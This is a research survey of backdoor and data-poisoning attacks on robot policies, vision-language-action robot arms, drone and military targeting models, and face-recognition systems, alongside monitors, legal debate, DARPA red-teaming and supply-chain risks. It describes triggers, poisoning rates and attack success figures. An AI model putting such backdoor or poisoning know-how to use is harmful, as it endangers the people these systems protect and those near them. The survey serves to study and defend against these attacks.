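The physical evidence most relevant to drones comes from a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave it a policy that used a camera and lidar to reach an indoor goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight ahead into an obstacle.

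The patch changes the camera picture but not the lidar's distance readings, which depend on where the robot is. The policy therefore receives the same patch with different distances, and a backdoor that worked with one set of readings may not work with another. To deal with this, the researchers trained the policy to respond to a range of similar patches. They poisoned 5% of the training data, trained the policies in a simulator, and then ran them on the real robot.

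| Policy | Reached the goal without the trigger | Did what the attacker wanted with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – |
| New attack, range of patches | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| New attack, one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| Best earlier attack | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Two other earlier attacks | 86% and 89% | 35% and 21% |

Earlier attacks had often worked very well in simulation. Research on policies still relies heavily on video games, where the attacker can control all of the policy's inputs. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, reports nearly 100% success across 12 Atari games. The TurtleBot3 results suggest that such figures are poor predictors of how well attacks work on robots.

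Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result for the fixed patch to the lidar readings. However, they did not test a robot with only a camera, so changes in light and viewing angle may explain part of the result. Such changes matter, because the success rate fell to 56.7% when the researchers left out training on patches of varied size, angle and brightness.

The paper describes an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data. But its method also adds training steps that push the policy toward the attacker's chosen action, so in practice the attacker would need to control the training, as a dishonest contractor might.

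A drone would be harder to attack this way. The robot's top speed was 0.22 meters per second, so a drone flying at 10 meters per second would move about 45 times as fast. An attack in the test also counted as successful if the robot carried out one chosen behavior, which is much less than making it follow a route.

### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers working with robot arms have come closer to making a machine follow a path chosen by an attacker. The arms are controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the arm's movements. These models learn mainly from demonstrations. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes earlier backdoors that disrupted the arm's movements or made it drop what it was holding, and adds one designed to make it carry out a whole series of actions.

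*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more reliable attack of this kind. The attack aims to make the model pick up any extra object that appears on the table and place it on a plate, whatever the instruction. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training demonstrations and tested four models on four sets of simulated tasks, then tried one of the models on a real robot arm.

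| Outcome | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model reaches the attacker's goal, with trigger | 78.2% | 57.5% |
| Backdoored model fails its own task, with trigger | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| Backdoored model fails its own task, no trigger | 12.6% | 40.0% |
| Untampered model fails its own task, no trigger | 8.8% | 37.5% |

The strongest earlier method, adapted from *AttackVLA*, reached the attacker's goal in only 15.5% of simulated trials. The earlier methods do better when the attacker poisons more of the data, so a higher poisoning rate would probably narrow the gap. But the arm would then often do worse at its normal tasks.

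On the real arm, 46 of 80 trials with the trigger ended at the attacker's goal. The arm failed its assigned task in 72 of the 80, but the attack probably didn't cause all of those failures, because even an untampered model failed in 30 of 80 trials without the trigger.

The simulations also show where attempts to control a whole path fail. With every method, the arm nearly always moved toward the extra object, but on one model, one of the earlier attacks failed in about half of all trials between lifting the object and letting go of it. With the new attack, on the same model and tasks, 90.2% of trials were still on course when the arm let go, and 86.4% ended with the object standing on the plate. Attacks on a drone's route would probably have a similar weakness, since a backdoor that reliably starts a detour might not complete it.

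Like the attacker in the TurtleBot3 study, this one controls how the model is trained. With ordinary training on the same poisoned data, the attack's success rate in that simulation was 68.8%, compared with 86.4% when the attacker controlled training. A careful customer might try further training on clean demonstrations, but this only lowered the rate from 86.4% to 73.4% and made the arm slightly worse at its normal tasks.

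In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger, rather than something the camera would see. They tested five models on five real-world tasks with a poisoning rate of 10%. The arm failed in 90% to 98% of the triggered trials, compared with 36% to 76% for two earlier attacks that used visible objects. In simulation, the visible triggers had worked more than 80% of the time on three of the four sets of tasks. The new trigger was probably more reliable because joint sensors report the same pose in any light.

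This attack was meant only to make the arm fail, and some untampered models already failed almost 20% of the time on certain tasks. The attacker must also be able to set the arm's starting pose. Guo, Jiang and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing this, but someone with that much access could sabotage an arm in simpler ways.

An attacker may not need to tamper with training. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that changes selected bits in a trained vision-language-action model so that it fails when a certain object is in view. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained policies for six Atari games without access to any training data. As with the face models altered after training, inspecting the training data would not reveal these backdoors.

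### Tests on drone software

Less is known about drones. In *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Mynuddin, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in models that steer drones. Other work concerns tasks that affect a drone's flight less directly.

One such task is following a moving person or vehicle. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) attacked trackers that store the target's appearance and search for the best match in each new frame. The target could escape by showing the trigger in only one or a few frames, and the attack worked in digital and physical tests. Vanishing attacks on detectors, by contrast, have to keep working frame after frame. If a tracker loses its target for a moment, it may start following something else.

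An attacker may not need a backdoor to misdirect a drone. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com, describes an attack on camera tracking that works on drones that have not been tampered with, which makes it an adversarial example. The drone manufacturer DJI told the site that it makes only civilian drones.

Drones also share computing work with one another. *A Triggerless Backdoor Attack and Defense Mechanism for Intelligent Task Offloading* (2022) studied policies that decide which jobs a drone should hand over to other machines. In simulations, the attack quickly made the system perform worse. That could delay a mission or drain batteries, but it would not directly steer a drone anywhere. The attack has no trigger in the usual sense, so it only loosely fits this report's definition of a backdoor.

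A backdoor in one member of a team can also harm the rest. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an attacker who adds a single "traitor" to a team of cooperating policies, or who is contracted to train the policies. *BLAST*, by Fang, Yan and colleagues, studies the same weakness. This weakness might matter for drone swarms, because uncompromised drones would react to the traitor's movements.

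Some papers use the word "backdoor" for something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SSD*, describe a "backdoor attack" on drone route planning, but it involves no tampered learned model. The attacker feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals when it turns or changes speed. The drone's navigation software predicts its position from motion sensors and then corrects the prediction using the satellite reading:

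$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{satellite reading} - \text{prediction})$$

The weight $K$ is larger when the prediction is less certain, as it is during maneuvers, so a false reading does more damage then. The drone flies off course because its position estimate is wrong, even though its route planner works correctly. *DroneTROJAN* (Calzada, Awal and colleagues, 2026) concerns tampered electronics.

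No public test of a backdoored model on a flying military drone seems to exist. In the closest test, Doan and colleagues flew a drone over cars with stickers on their roofs, but the stickers affected the labels in the drone's video, not its course. Policy backdoors have worked on a slow ground robot and on robot arms, but they remain untested at a drone's speed and height. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

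### Watching the policy's actions

Most defenses try to find the trigger or retrain the policy. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, instead watch what the policy does while it is running. At each step, a policy of the simplest kind gives every possible action a probability. Their program compares these probabilities with records of normal behavior:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

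Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at step $t$, $\mu_k$ is its normal average, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the probability normally varies. A high $D_t$ means the policy is behaving unusually. If $D_t$ stays high for five steps, the program starts replacing about half of the policy's actions with the usual ones.

The table shows how backdoored policies performed in four of the tests. The first two rows give average game scores, and the others give the share of games won.

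| Test | No trigger, no defense | Trigger, no defense | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Simulated sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Cooperating team | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

The program restored performance almost completely without being given the trigger, and it barely affected play when no trigger was present. But all the tests took place in games and simulated contests. The program also needs records of normal behavior, which may become outdated when conditions change. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who know about the defense.

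The correction would be a particular problem on a drone because, in the single-policy version, the program chooses the replacement action based on elapsed time rather than the policy's current observations. That may work in a game that starts the same way each time, but on a new route, the action usually taken 40 seconds into a flight could steer the drone into a building. Alerting an operator or holding position would probably be safer.

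Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis instead trained simple classifiers on the policy's internal activity during normal runs. The best classifier detected up to 92% of the runs with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of normal runs. The tests used a small simulated grid in which the policy had to avoid lava. The trigger was an arrangement of ordinary lava squares, so a program that searched the picture for a strange object would have missed it. The researchers suggest handing control to a human after an alarm. For a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean about 30 unnecessary handovers.

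### Other sensors, geofences and operators

Extra sensors protect a robot only if something other than the backdoored policy acts on their readings. The TurtleBot3's lidar gave correct distances throughout, but the backdoored policy still drove the robot into an obstacle. A separate program that stopped the robot whenever the lidar measured a very short distance, regardless of the policy's output, could have prevented the collision.

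A geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, can also work independently of the policy. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, explain that manufacturers of civilian drones usually load flight restrictions in advance. Authorities have few ways to enforce restrictions they announce at short notice, for example around a large crowd.

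A geofence also depends on knowing where the drone is. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), researchers attacked the sensor data of a real four-rotor drone. An ordinary safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, failed to keep the drone out of a forbidden area in some attacks, while a hardened version brought it back to safety. A backdoored policy does not tamper with the position sensors, so an ordinary geofence should work better against it than against false satellite signals. But the geofence would not stop the drone from flying to the wrong place inside the permitted area.

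Small deviations are also difficult for other automatic checks to catch. *ASGARD* (2026) studies attackers who change a drone's commands after the policy has issued them, and notes that hardware safety systems are designed for catastrophic failures such as the loss of a motor. These systems would miss gradual changes and presumably also a backdoor that turned the drone by 5 degrees. Comparing the drone's position with its planned route would reveal an error of 87 meters if the route were fixed and the position accurate.

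A human operator can make the same comparison. According to Rout and Kumar, the ground station shows the drone's position and other flight data, can display live video, and lets the operator take manual control. This requires a working radio link, so if a drone had switched to learned control because an enemy was jamming its signals, an operator could not correct it.

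## Proposals to poison an enemy's drones

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued that the United States should secretly corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train their military AI. Enemy drones might then misidentify American vehicles. The article appeared in Articles of War, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, and gives Conti's own views, not the Army's.

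Conti's proposal covers ordinary poisoning as well as backdoors, which the article describes as the ultimate goal.

### Covert action under US law

Conti bases the proposal on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the US government's role. The president must approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead the operation with support from the Defense Department, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Unlike that raid, which was over in one night, poisoned data might have no effect for years.

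The poisoning could take place in peacetime. Conti compares it to what US doctrine calls preparation of the environment, which is secret work to create favorable conditions for a later operation. The article also relies on a Defense Department manual that permits intelligence activities against foreign military technology. Conti acknowledges that the manual names no specific cyber techniques, so applying it to data poisoning is an interpretation. These rules cover who in Washington may approve an operation, and do not settle whether it would be lawful under international law.

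Conti expects poisoning to cost the attacker little but force the victim to spend heavily on checking its data and models. An army that lost confidence in its targeting software might return to slower human decisions. If it kept using the software, it would make more mistakes. But the enemy would lose confidence only if it suspected tampering, and its drones are most likely to keep misidentifying vehicles if it suspects nothing. The United States could therefore probably get both benefits only at different times.

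Conti also expects retaliation, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. Poisoned American systems might misidentify friendly troops as enemies, misread terrain or give critical supplies a low priority. The risk of retaliation seems a strong argument against making poisoning a normal tool of statecraft. Conti answers that adversaries are already developing it, so the United States needs both defenses and a poisoning capability of its own. The article gives no example of an adversary poisoning a military model.

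### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, had earlier tested how easily an enemy could hide from military AI. They imagined US forces searching for one valuable object with aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted speech. They studied only adversarial examples meant to hide something, not backdoors.

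For the camera test, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors. Adding the patterns digitally reduced detection rates almost to zero. The printed patterns worked only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not make them out from higher up. A pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which real surveillance aircraft operate, which would rule out hiding a moving vehicle.

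The researchers add that even a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would not hide a vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. Like the earlier calculation for alarms, this one assumes that each frame is independent of the others, so the real gaps could be longer.

The table shows results for the other two sensors. The radar score measures how well a model located and named vehicles, and the speech score is the share of recordings in which a model identified the speaker. All the attacks were simulated.

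| Sensor | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Metal reflectors on the vehicles | 57% | 32% |
| Radar | Same reflectors, model retrained on them | 57% | 56% |
| Speech | Specially calculated noise | 82% | 70% |
| Speech | Lower volume | 82% | 75% |
| Speech | Ordinary static | 82% | 56% |
| Speech | Lower sampling rate | 82% | 32% |

The calculated noise is the only adversarial example among the speech attacks, and it did much less damage than static or a lower sampling rate, neither of which requires any knowledge of AI. The reflectors would be a poor way to hide a vehicle even before retraining, because they show up as bright spots that attract attention.

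Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary deception is often cheaper and more effective. They reasoned partly that an attacker needs to know a lot about the model, but their own evidence for this is mixed. In a test on small images, an attacker with full knowledge cut a model's accuracy from 73% to 8%, but one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. The researchers suggest that the second attacker's substitute data may have been unusually similar to the model's training data.

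They left decoys for future work. That omission matters because backdoored detectors have learned to report nonexistent objects more easily than to miss real ones.

### What changes when the attack comes during training

RAND did not test poisoning, so its results do not directly refute Conti. Distance is still a problem for any backdoor with a visible trigger, because training cannot make a detector respond to something the camera does not record. Doan and colleagues flew a drone over cars with stickers on their roofs at a height of only about 20 meters (66 feet), within the range at which RAND's printed patterns also had an effect.

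Conti's example might not need a separate trigger. If poisoned data taught a drone to mislabel a certain American vehicle, the vehicle's own shape would serve as the trigger, and the mistake would occur at any distance from which the drone could normally recognize the vehicle. But an enemy that builds a drone to find American vehicles would presumably test it on pictures of them, and a model that consistently mislabeled one type would fail. The poisoning would escape notice only if the test pictures carried the same false labels or didn't include that vehicle. A rare trigger would avoid this problem, but the drone might not be able to see it from far away.

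The attacker would need less knowledge of the finished model but more influence over how it was made, possibly years before anyone used it. The results could also be hard to predict. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on real road signs, attacks that only poisoned training data ranged from nearly useless to fairly effective. A government that poisoned a foreign drone's data could not run such a test on the finished drone, so it might not learn whether the attack had worked until a war began. Conti claims only that poisoning may make misidentification more likely, and suggests combining it with camouflage and decoys. Poisoning would add little if camouflage and decoys alone hid the vehicle, as RAND's findings suggest they often might.

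Extra sensors would help against poisoning too, since a sticker that activates a backdoor in a camera's model wouldn't affect a separate radar model. But Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a majority vote among sensors. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. If a learned model combines the sensors, an attacker could also target that model, as happened with the TurtleBot3's policy.

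Retraining is less reliable against a backdoor than it was against RAND's radar reflectors, because the researchers knew what the reflectors looked like and could train the model on them. An army that doesn't know the trigger can only retrain on ordinary pictures, which leaves some backdoors partly intact.

### Damage to civilian systems

To limit harm to civilians, Conti would poison only models with a military purpose. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives reasons to doubt that the damage would be limited to military systems. Armed forces, civilian agencies and companies often reuse the same public data and models, so a single corrupted source could affect military surveillance, emergency response and financial monitoring at once. Poisoned forecasts of electricity demand could contribute to blackouts that reach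 hospitals as well as military bases.

Hershkovitz says data poisoning is now a practical method. The memorandum's four main cases support this for chatbots, public information sources and medical models, but none involves a weapon. Hershkovitz cites Conti's article, among other sources, for the military consequences, such as missed enemy forces and attacks on friendly troops, so the memorandum is not independent evidence that Conti's plan would work. The memorandum also uses a sticker on a stop sign to illustrate how a trigger can activate hidden poisoning, but the model fooled in the cited experiment had not been poisoned.

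The memorandum is more persuasive about why poisoned results are hard to notice. Errors in supply or maintenance forecasts can look like an ordinary decline in a model's accuracy. Errors in satellite surveillance might last for months because nobody on the ground can easily check them. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will happen and to practice making decisions with AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

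*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) examines systems that help commanders choose targets and plan operations. These systems usually work better with more data, so armed forces combine secret intelligence with commercial and public information. This also gives an enemy more data to corrupt. Businesses and civilian services can rely on the same information, so an attacker who only wants to fool a targeting system could also cause economic loss, civilian harm or escalation.

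Bresnick and Probasco describe a near miss in which the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system that combined intelligence with public data had led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They use the case to show the risk of mixing sources, not as an example of poisoning. An attacker could exploit the same weakness without a backdoor by changing the information the system analyzes instead of its training data.

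RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between rival states. It covers credibility, escalation, trust and the problem of identifying the attacker. A government that discovered a backdoor in its drones during peacetime might take it as a sign that somebody was preparing for war. That would be a reasonable inference under Conti's plan, which presents peacetime poisoning as preparation for a possible conflict.

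### When a poisoned weapon hits civilians

The law of armed conflict requires each side to attack only combatants and military objectives (the rule of distinction) and to take precautions such as checking the target. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a poisoned drone mistakes a bus for a military truck and fires at it, the country that launched the drone carried out the attack, but the country that poisoned its AI model helped cause the mistake.

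Some writers emphasize the duties of the country that uses the weapon. Davit Khachatryan argues that the obligation of distinction already applies when a targeting model is being designed and validated. If its training data is biased, incomplete or outdated, the model could mistake a school for an ammunition depot. By this reasoning, an army should also check whether somebody has tampered with the data.

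Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a stricter view. It argues that a country cannot comply with the law if it fields a system without sufficiently understanding its behavior, and that it cannot excuse missing precautions by saying it had too little time if it deliberately created the shortage. Ordinary tests rarely reveal backdoors, so it matters how much understanding is sufficient. If an army must rule out every hidden behavior, it may be unable to field any learned targeting model lawfully, but an army that only has to pass ordinary tests could meet the standard and still hit the bus.

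According to *Year Ahead 2026 – Poisoned Wells Before The War*, also in Articles of War, a poisoning operation during an armed conflict may itself count as an attack if it could reasonably be expected to cause injury or damage. The poisoner would then have to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The side using the corrupted system would still have to follow the ordinary rules.

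*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes foreseeable harm as the test for when responsibility passes to whoever created a countermeasure against AI. The article gives the example of a force that makes an enemy weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. Civilian deaths are easy to foresee in that case, but harder to foresee if the countermeasure only makes the enemy overlook a truck.

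The bus falls somewhere between these examples, and the backdoor experiments suggest that such accidents are possible. One of Gu and colleagues' stop-sign backdoors also made the detector less accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs. A drone poisoned to mislabel military trucks might likewise make more mistakes about civilian vehicles. A poisoner who knew of such results would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

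As a safeguard, Conti proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This may not be possible, because patterns other than the attacker's own can sometimes activate a backdoor. The poisoner also loses control once the enemy has copied the backdoor onto its drones. The law normally expects an attacker to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, but by then the poisoner could not do so.

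*Poisoned Wells Before The War* argues that the law works fairly well for data poisoning once fighting has begun, but that poisoning in peacetime is harder to judge. Conti's plan concentrates on peacetime. Conti holds that distinction, proportionality and necessity are not legally binding outside armed conflict, but recommends following them as policy, partly to protect the reputation of the United States. A government can waive its own policy more easily than a treaty, and the poisoned weapon might kill people years later, when the law of armed conflict does apply.

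The label the drone learns to give American vehicles could raise another legal problem. Camouflage is lawful, but the law forbids perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) extends the idea to machines. It defines AI-on-AI perfidy as one AI system imitating a protected status so that another holds its fire, with the intent to exploit this restraint to attack.

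A backdoor that made drones overlook a vehicle would probably not meet this definition, because the vehicle would not be imitating anything protected. A backdoor that made them label soldiers as civilians, as in IARPA's example of the military patch, would come closer to meeting it, especially if the soldiers then attacked. It is unclear whether wearing the patch would count as imitation, since only the poisoned model would label the wearer a civilian and a human observer would still see a soldier.

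Secrecy makes responsibility harder to establish. Conti expects that an adversary whose corrupted weapon harmed civilians might blame the United States, particularly if it found evidence of interference. The adversary might also make this accusation falsely, because poisoning would be a convenient excuse for its own mistake and the claim would be hard to disprove.

### DARPA's attempt to measure the threat

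Conti and the RAND researchers disagree partly because nobody has good public evidence of how attacks on military AI work in the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the SABER program to collect some. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the model. SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack working military vehicles and drones under realistic conditions.

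The program's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, described two exercises of nine months each. In the first, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone with rotors flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the red team tries to make it fail. Each exercise includes four experiments, which score the red team's effectiveness as

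$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The first experiment sets a baseline for $R$, and the later ones aim to raise it by 10%, 20% and 40%.

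Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 5 to 3 meters per second, so $P = 0.6$, and $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.4$. With equal weights, $R = 2$. If the red team then halves the time and cost, $R$ rises to about 2.86, an increase of 43%, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score measures how practical an attack is as well as how harmful, and practicality was also RAND's main concern. Readers would need to see $P$ separately to judge the danger to a drone.

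SABER may produce limited evidence about backdoors. Bastian includes poisoned data and backdoor triggers among the possible attacks, but the exercises use systems that other teams have already built, so the red team may concentrate on attacks that work after training. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) also excludes large language models, so the exercises would not test decision-support systems that use them.

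In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and communications around it. Face-recognition tests by Le Roux and colleagues support this point, because untampered parts of a system often stopped the attack.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. Most public news about the program concerns contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes developing physical attacks and taking part in field tests. DARPA plans to hold the drone exercise after the one with ground vehicles and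 to keep some of the work classified, so the public may never see all the results. Its *SABER* page still describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

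## Supply chains for cameras, drones and their models

In 2026, a routine security check on the Royal Navy's new drone boats found that their cameras were sending signals to a device in China. The Telegraph broke the story, and the Ministry of Defence then confirmed to the defense news site The War Zone that it had found a problem (*Chinese Components In Royal Navy’s New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*). The case did not involve a backdoored model, but it shows how little a buyer may know about the parts inside a product, which can include a learned model made by someone else.

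### Cameras that contacted China

The boats are K3 Scouts, made by the British company Kraken. According to LBC's *Spy cameras on Navy drones used by UK's elite special forces*, the Navy bought 20 of them. The signals were "heartbeats", automatic messages confirming that a camera is online and working. The ministry said it found no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or systems, or that any of its data had left those systems. TWZ suggests that the ministry may not count heartbeats as its own data, which would make its statement consistent with the Telegraph's report.

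The Navy removed the cameras' internet connection. Kraken said that it had audited the boats with the Navy and closed any weaknesses.

Nothing published shows that pictures left the boats, although Alicia Kearns, the opposition's security spokesperson, wrote of cameras recording the faces and training of special forces while data flowed to China. Heartbeats could still be useful to a spy. A security consultant argues in TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain* that they can reveal when a device is switched on and for how long, which might be more useful when combined with other intelligence.

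Kraken had bought the cameras from another company, which had given assurances about their security. Kraken also said the cameras complied with the NDAA, a US defense law that bars parts from certain manufacturers. A compliant camera can still contain Chinese parts if they come from a manufacturer the law does not restrict. The consultant says that defense buyers often know their direct suppliers well but not the companies further down the chain.

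In *Unmanned Air Systems*, a written answer to Parliament, the British defence minister Pollard (2025) said that the ministry buys no Chinese-made drones for operations, but declined to say what share of its drones' components are Chinese. Two weeks later, in another answer, *China* (2025), Pollard accepted that Chinese components in British military technology carry risk.

A backdoor would have been harder to find than the heartbeat messages. A tester can record a camera's network traffic without knowing what to look for, but a backdoored detector sends nothing and would behave normally throughout that check. Disconnecting the camera from the internet would not disable the backdoor either, because the trigger is in the scene the camera films.

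### Where drones get their models

Ukrainian developers usually build target-recognition models from existing open models to save time and money, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the US think tank CSIS. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same research, adds that they then retrain these models intensively on classified battle footage, sometimes for a single sector of the front or one type of drone.

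Specialist companies often supply the finished software as a small module that other manufacturers install. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells one with a model trained on open-source data to recognize soldiers, tanks and civilian cars. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a $50 to $100 guidance module that dozens of drone manufacturers use. A drone maker may therefore know very little about how its model was trained.

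Training data also comes from many people. Ukraine's defense ministry didn't have enough staff to label its drone footage, so volunteers and private companies helped, following common rules. Approved developers can train their own models on parts of this collection inside the ministry's system. The arrangement helps a country at war improve its models quickly, but it also puts many people in the same position as the hypothetical attacker described by Chen, Liu and colleagues, a dishonest member of the labeling team. CSIS does not report that anyone has abused the arrangement.

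The ministry also keeps a separate set of test pictures, including tanks in unusual colors, in bushes and under nets. Like other clean test pictures, these would probably not reveal a backdoor.

Russia relies on open models as well. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russian developers adapt the object detector YOLO and several American, European and Chinese language models for military use, and run them on their own closed systems. A closed system stops a model from contacting its maker, but it does not remove a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developers downloaded them.

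Civilian software may also be used in Russian weapons. An operator of the Lancet attack drone mentioned an AI feature called "Ira" that guides the drone in the last moments before impact. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found a similar name, IRRA, in the manufacturer's descriptions of its civilian drones, which look for fires and faults in energy infrastructure. The study infers that the Lancet and the civilian drones use the same software, which is plausible but depends heavily on the similarity of the names.

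The best-documented parts are the computers, because investigators can take apart a captured drone. Ukraine's defense intelligence service examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it says can search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the V2U's computer uses a Chinese board with a Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI computer from the US company Nvidia. Hubina gives the board's model number as A203, but Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) gives A603. Germany's Vector reconnaissance drone, which Ukraine flies, also carries a Jetson Orin.

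CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. US companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, and China supplied less than 9% of all the components. These counts don't show where the models came from, because a Jetson runs whatever model its owner loads. Unlike a chip, which often has its maker's name on it, a file of weights may contain no record of who trained the model or on what data.

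A backdoor in the V2U would also be unusually bad for the drone's owner. Ukrainian specialists found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it, so nobody could correct a mistake during the flight.

If both armies and a maker of security cameras built their models from the same public detector, a backdoor in it could reach all three. Retraining might weaken the backdoor without removing it, as happened with the bear T-shirt backdoor. Ukraine trains many small models for particular drones, which might limit the damage from a poisoned set of battle footage, but this would help less if all those models started from the same weights.

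### Where entry systems get theirs

Makers of entry systems disclose less about their models, and nobody has dismantled door terminals in large numbers. One public dataset gives some idea of how face data spreads. In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people collected from the web, and withdrew it in 2019. The Financial Times reported that year that researchers at companies including Hitachi, Panasonic, SenseTime and Megvii had cited the dataset in their papers. SenseTime and Megvii also sell face recognition for building entrances. The citations do not prove that any company trained its products on the dataset.

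Copies and edited versions stayed in circulation after Microsoft withdrew the original dataset, so developers could still get the photographs from other sources and train on them. The original also contained many mislabeled faces, so other researchers made cleaned versions. A few dozen deliberately mislabeled faces would be hard to notice among so many accidental errors.

A terminal may also carry a brand that isn't its maker's. Kaspersky's notices about the flaws it found in the ZKTeco terminal list two Smartec-branded products that use ZKTeco's technology. A customer who rejected ZKTeco because of the flaws could have bought much the same device under the Smartec name. If the terminal's face model had a backdoor, switching brands might not avoid it.

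### What has happened at each entry point

The evidence on training data comes mainly from researchers. The files in a large public dataset can be spread over many servers, and some of those servers' domain names expire and go on sale. Anyone who buys one can replace the files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements. Reese and colleagues describe two 2023 presentations of this weakness, by Carlini and Pearce. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets.

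In a collection of 400 million pictures, 0.01% is 40,000 pictures. At about that share, one of the face-recognition attacks described earlier worked and another failed, so buying a few domains would not guarantee a working backdoor. Carlini's team showed that an attacker could have poisoned the collections, but it did not report that anyone had.

Real attackers have poisoned at least one machine-learning system. Reese and colleagues cite repeated attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter about what counts as spam. These attempts were ordinary poisoning, with no hidden trigger.

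Public model repositories have had more incidents. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that in early 2024 security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models. The models used a file format that can contain program code, which runs when somebody loads the file. Other researchers were still finding such models there a year later. Smith and Ingram, who work at the US research laboratory Sandia, blame this partly on a lack of alternative formats and on developers who care more about performance than security.

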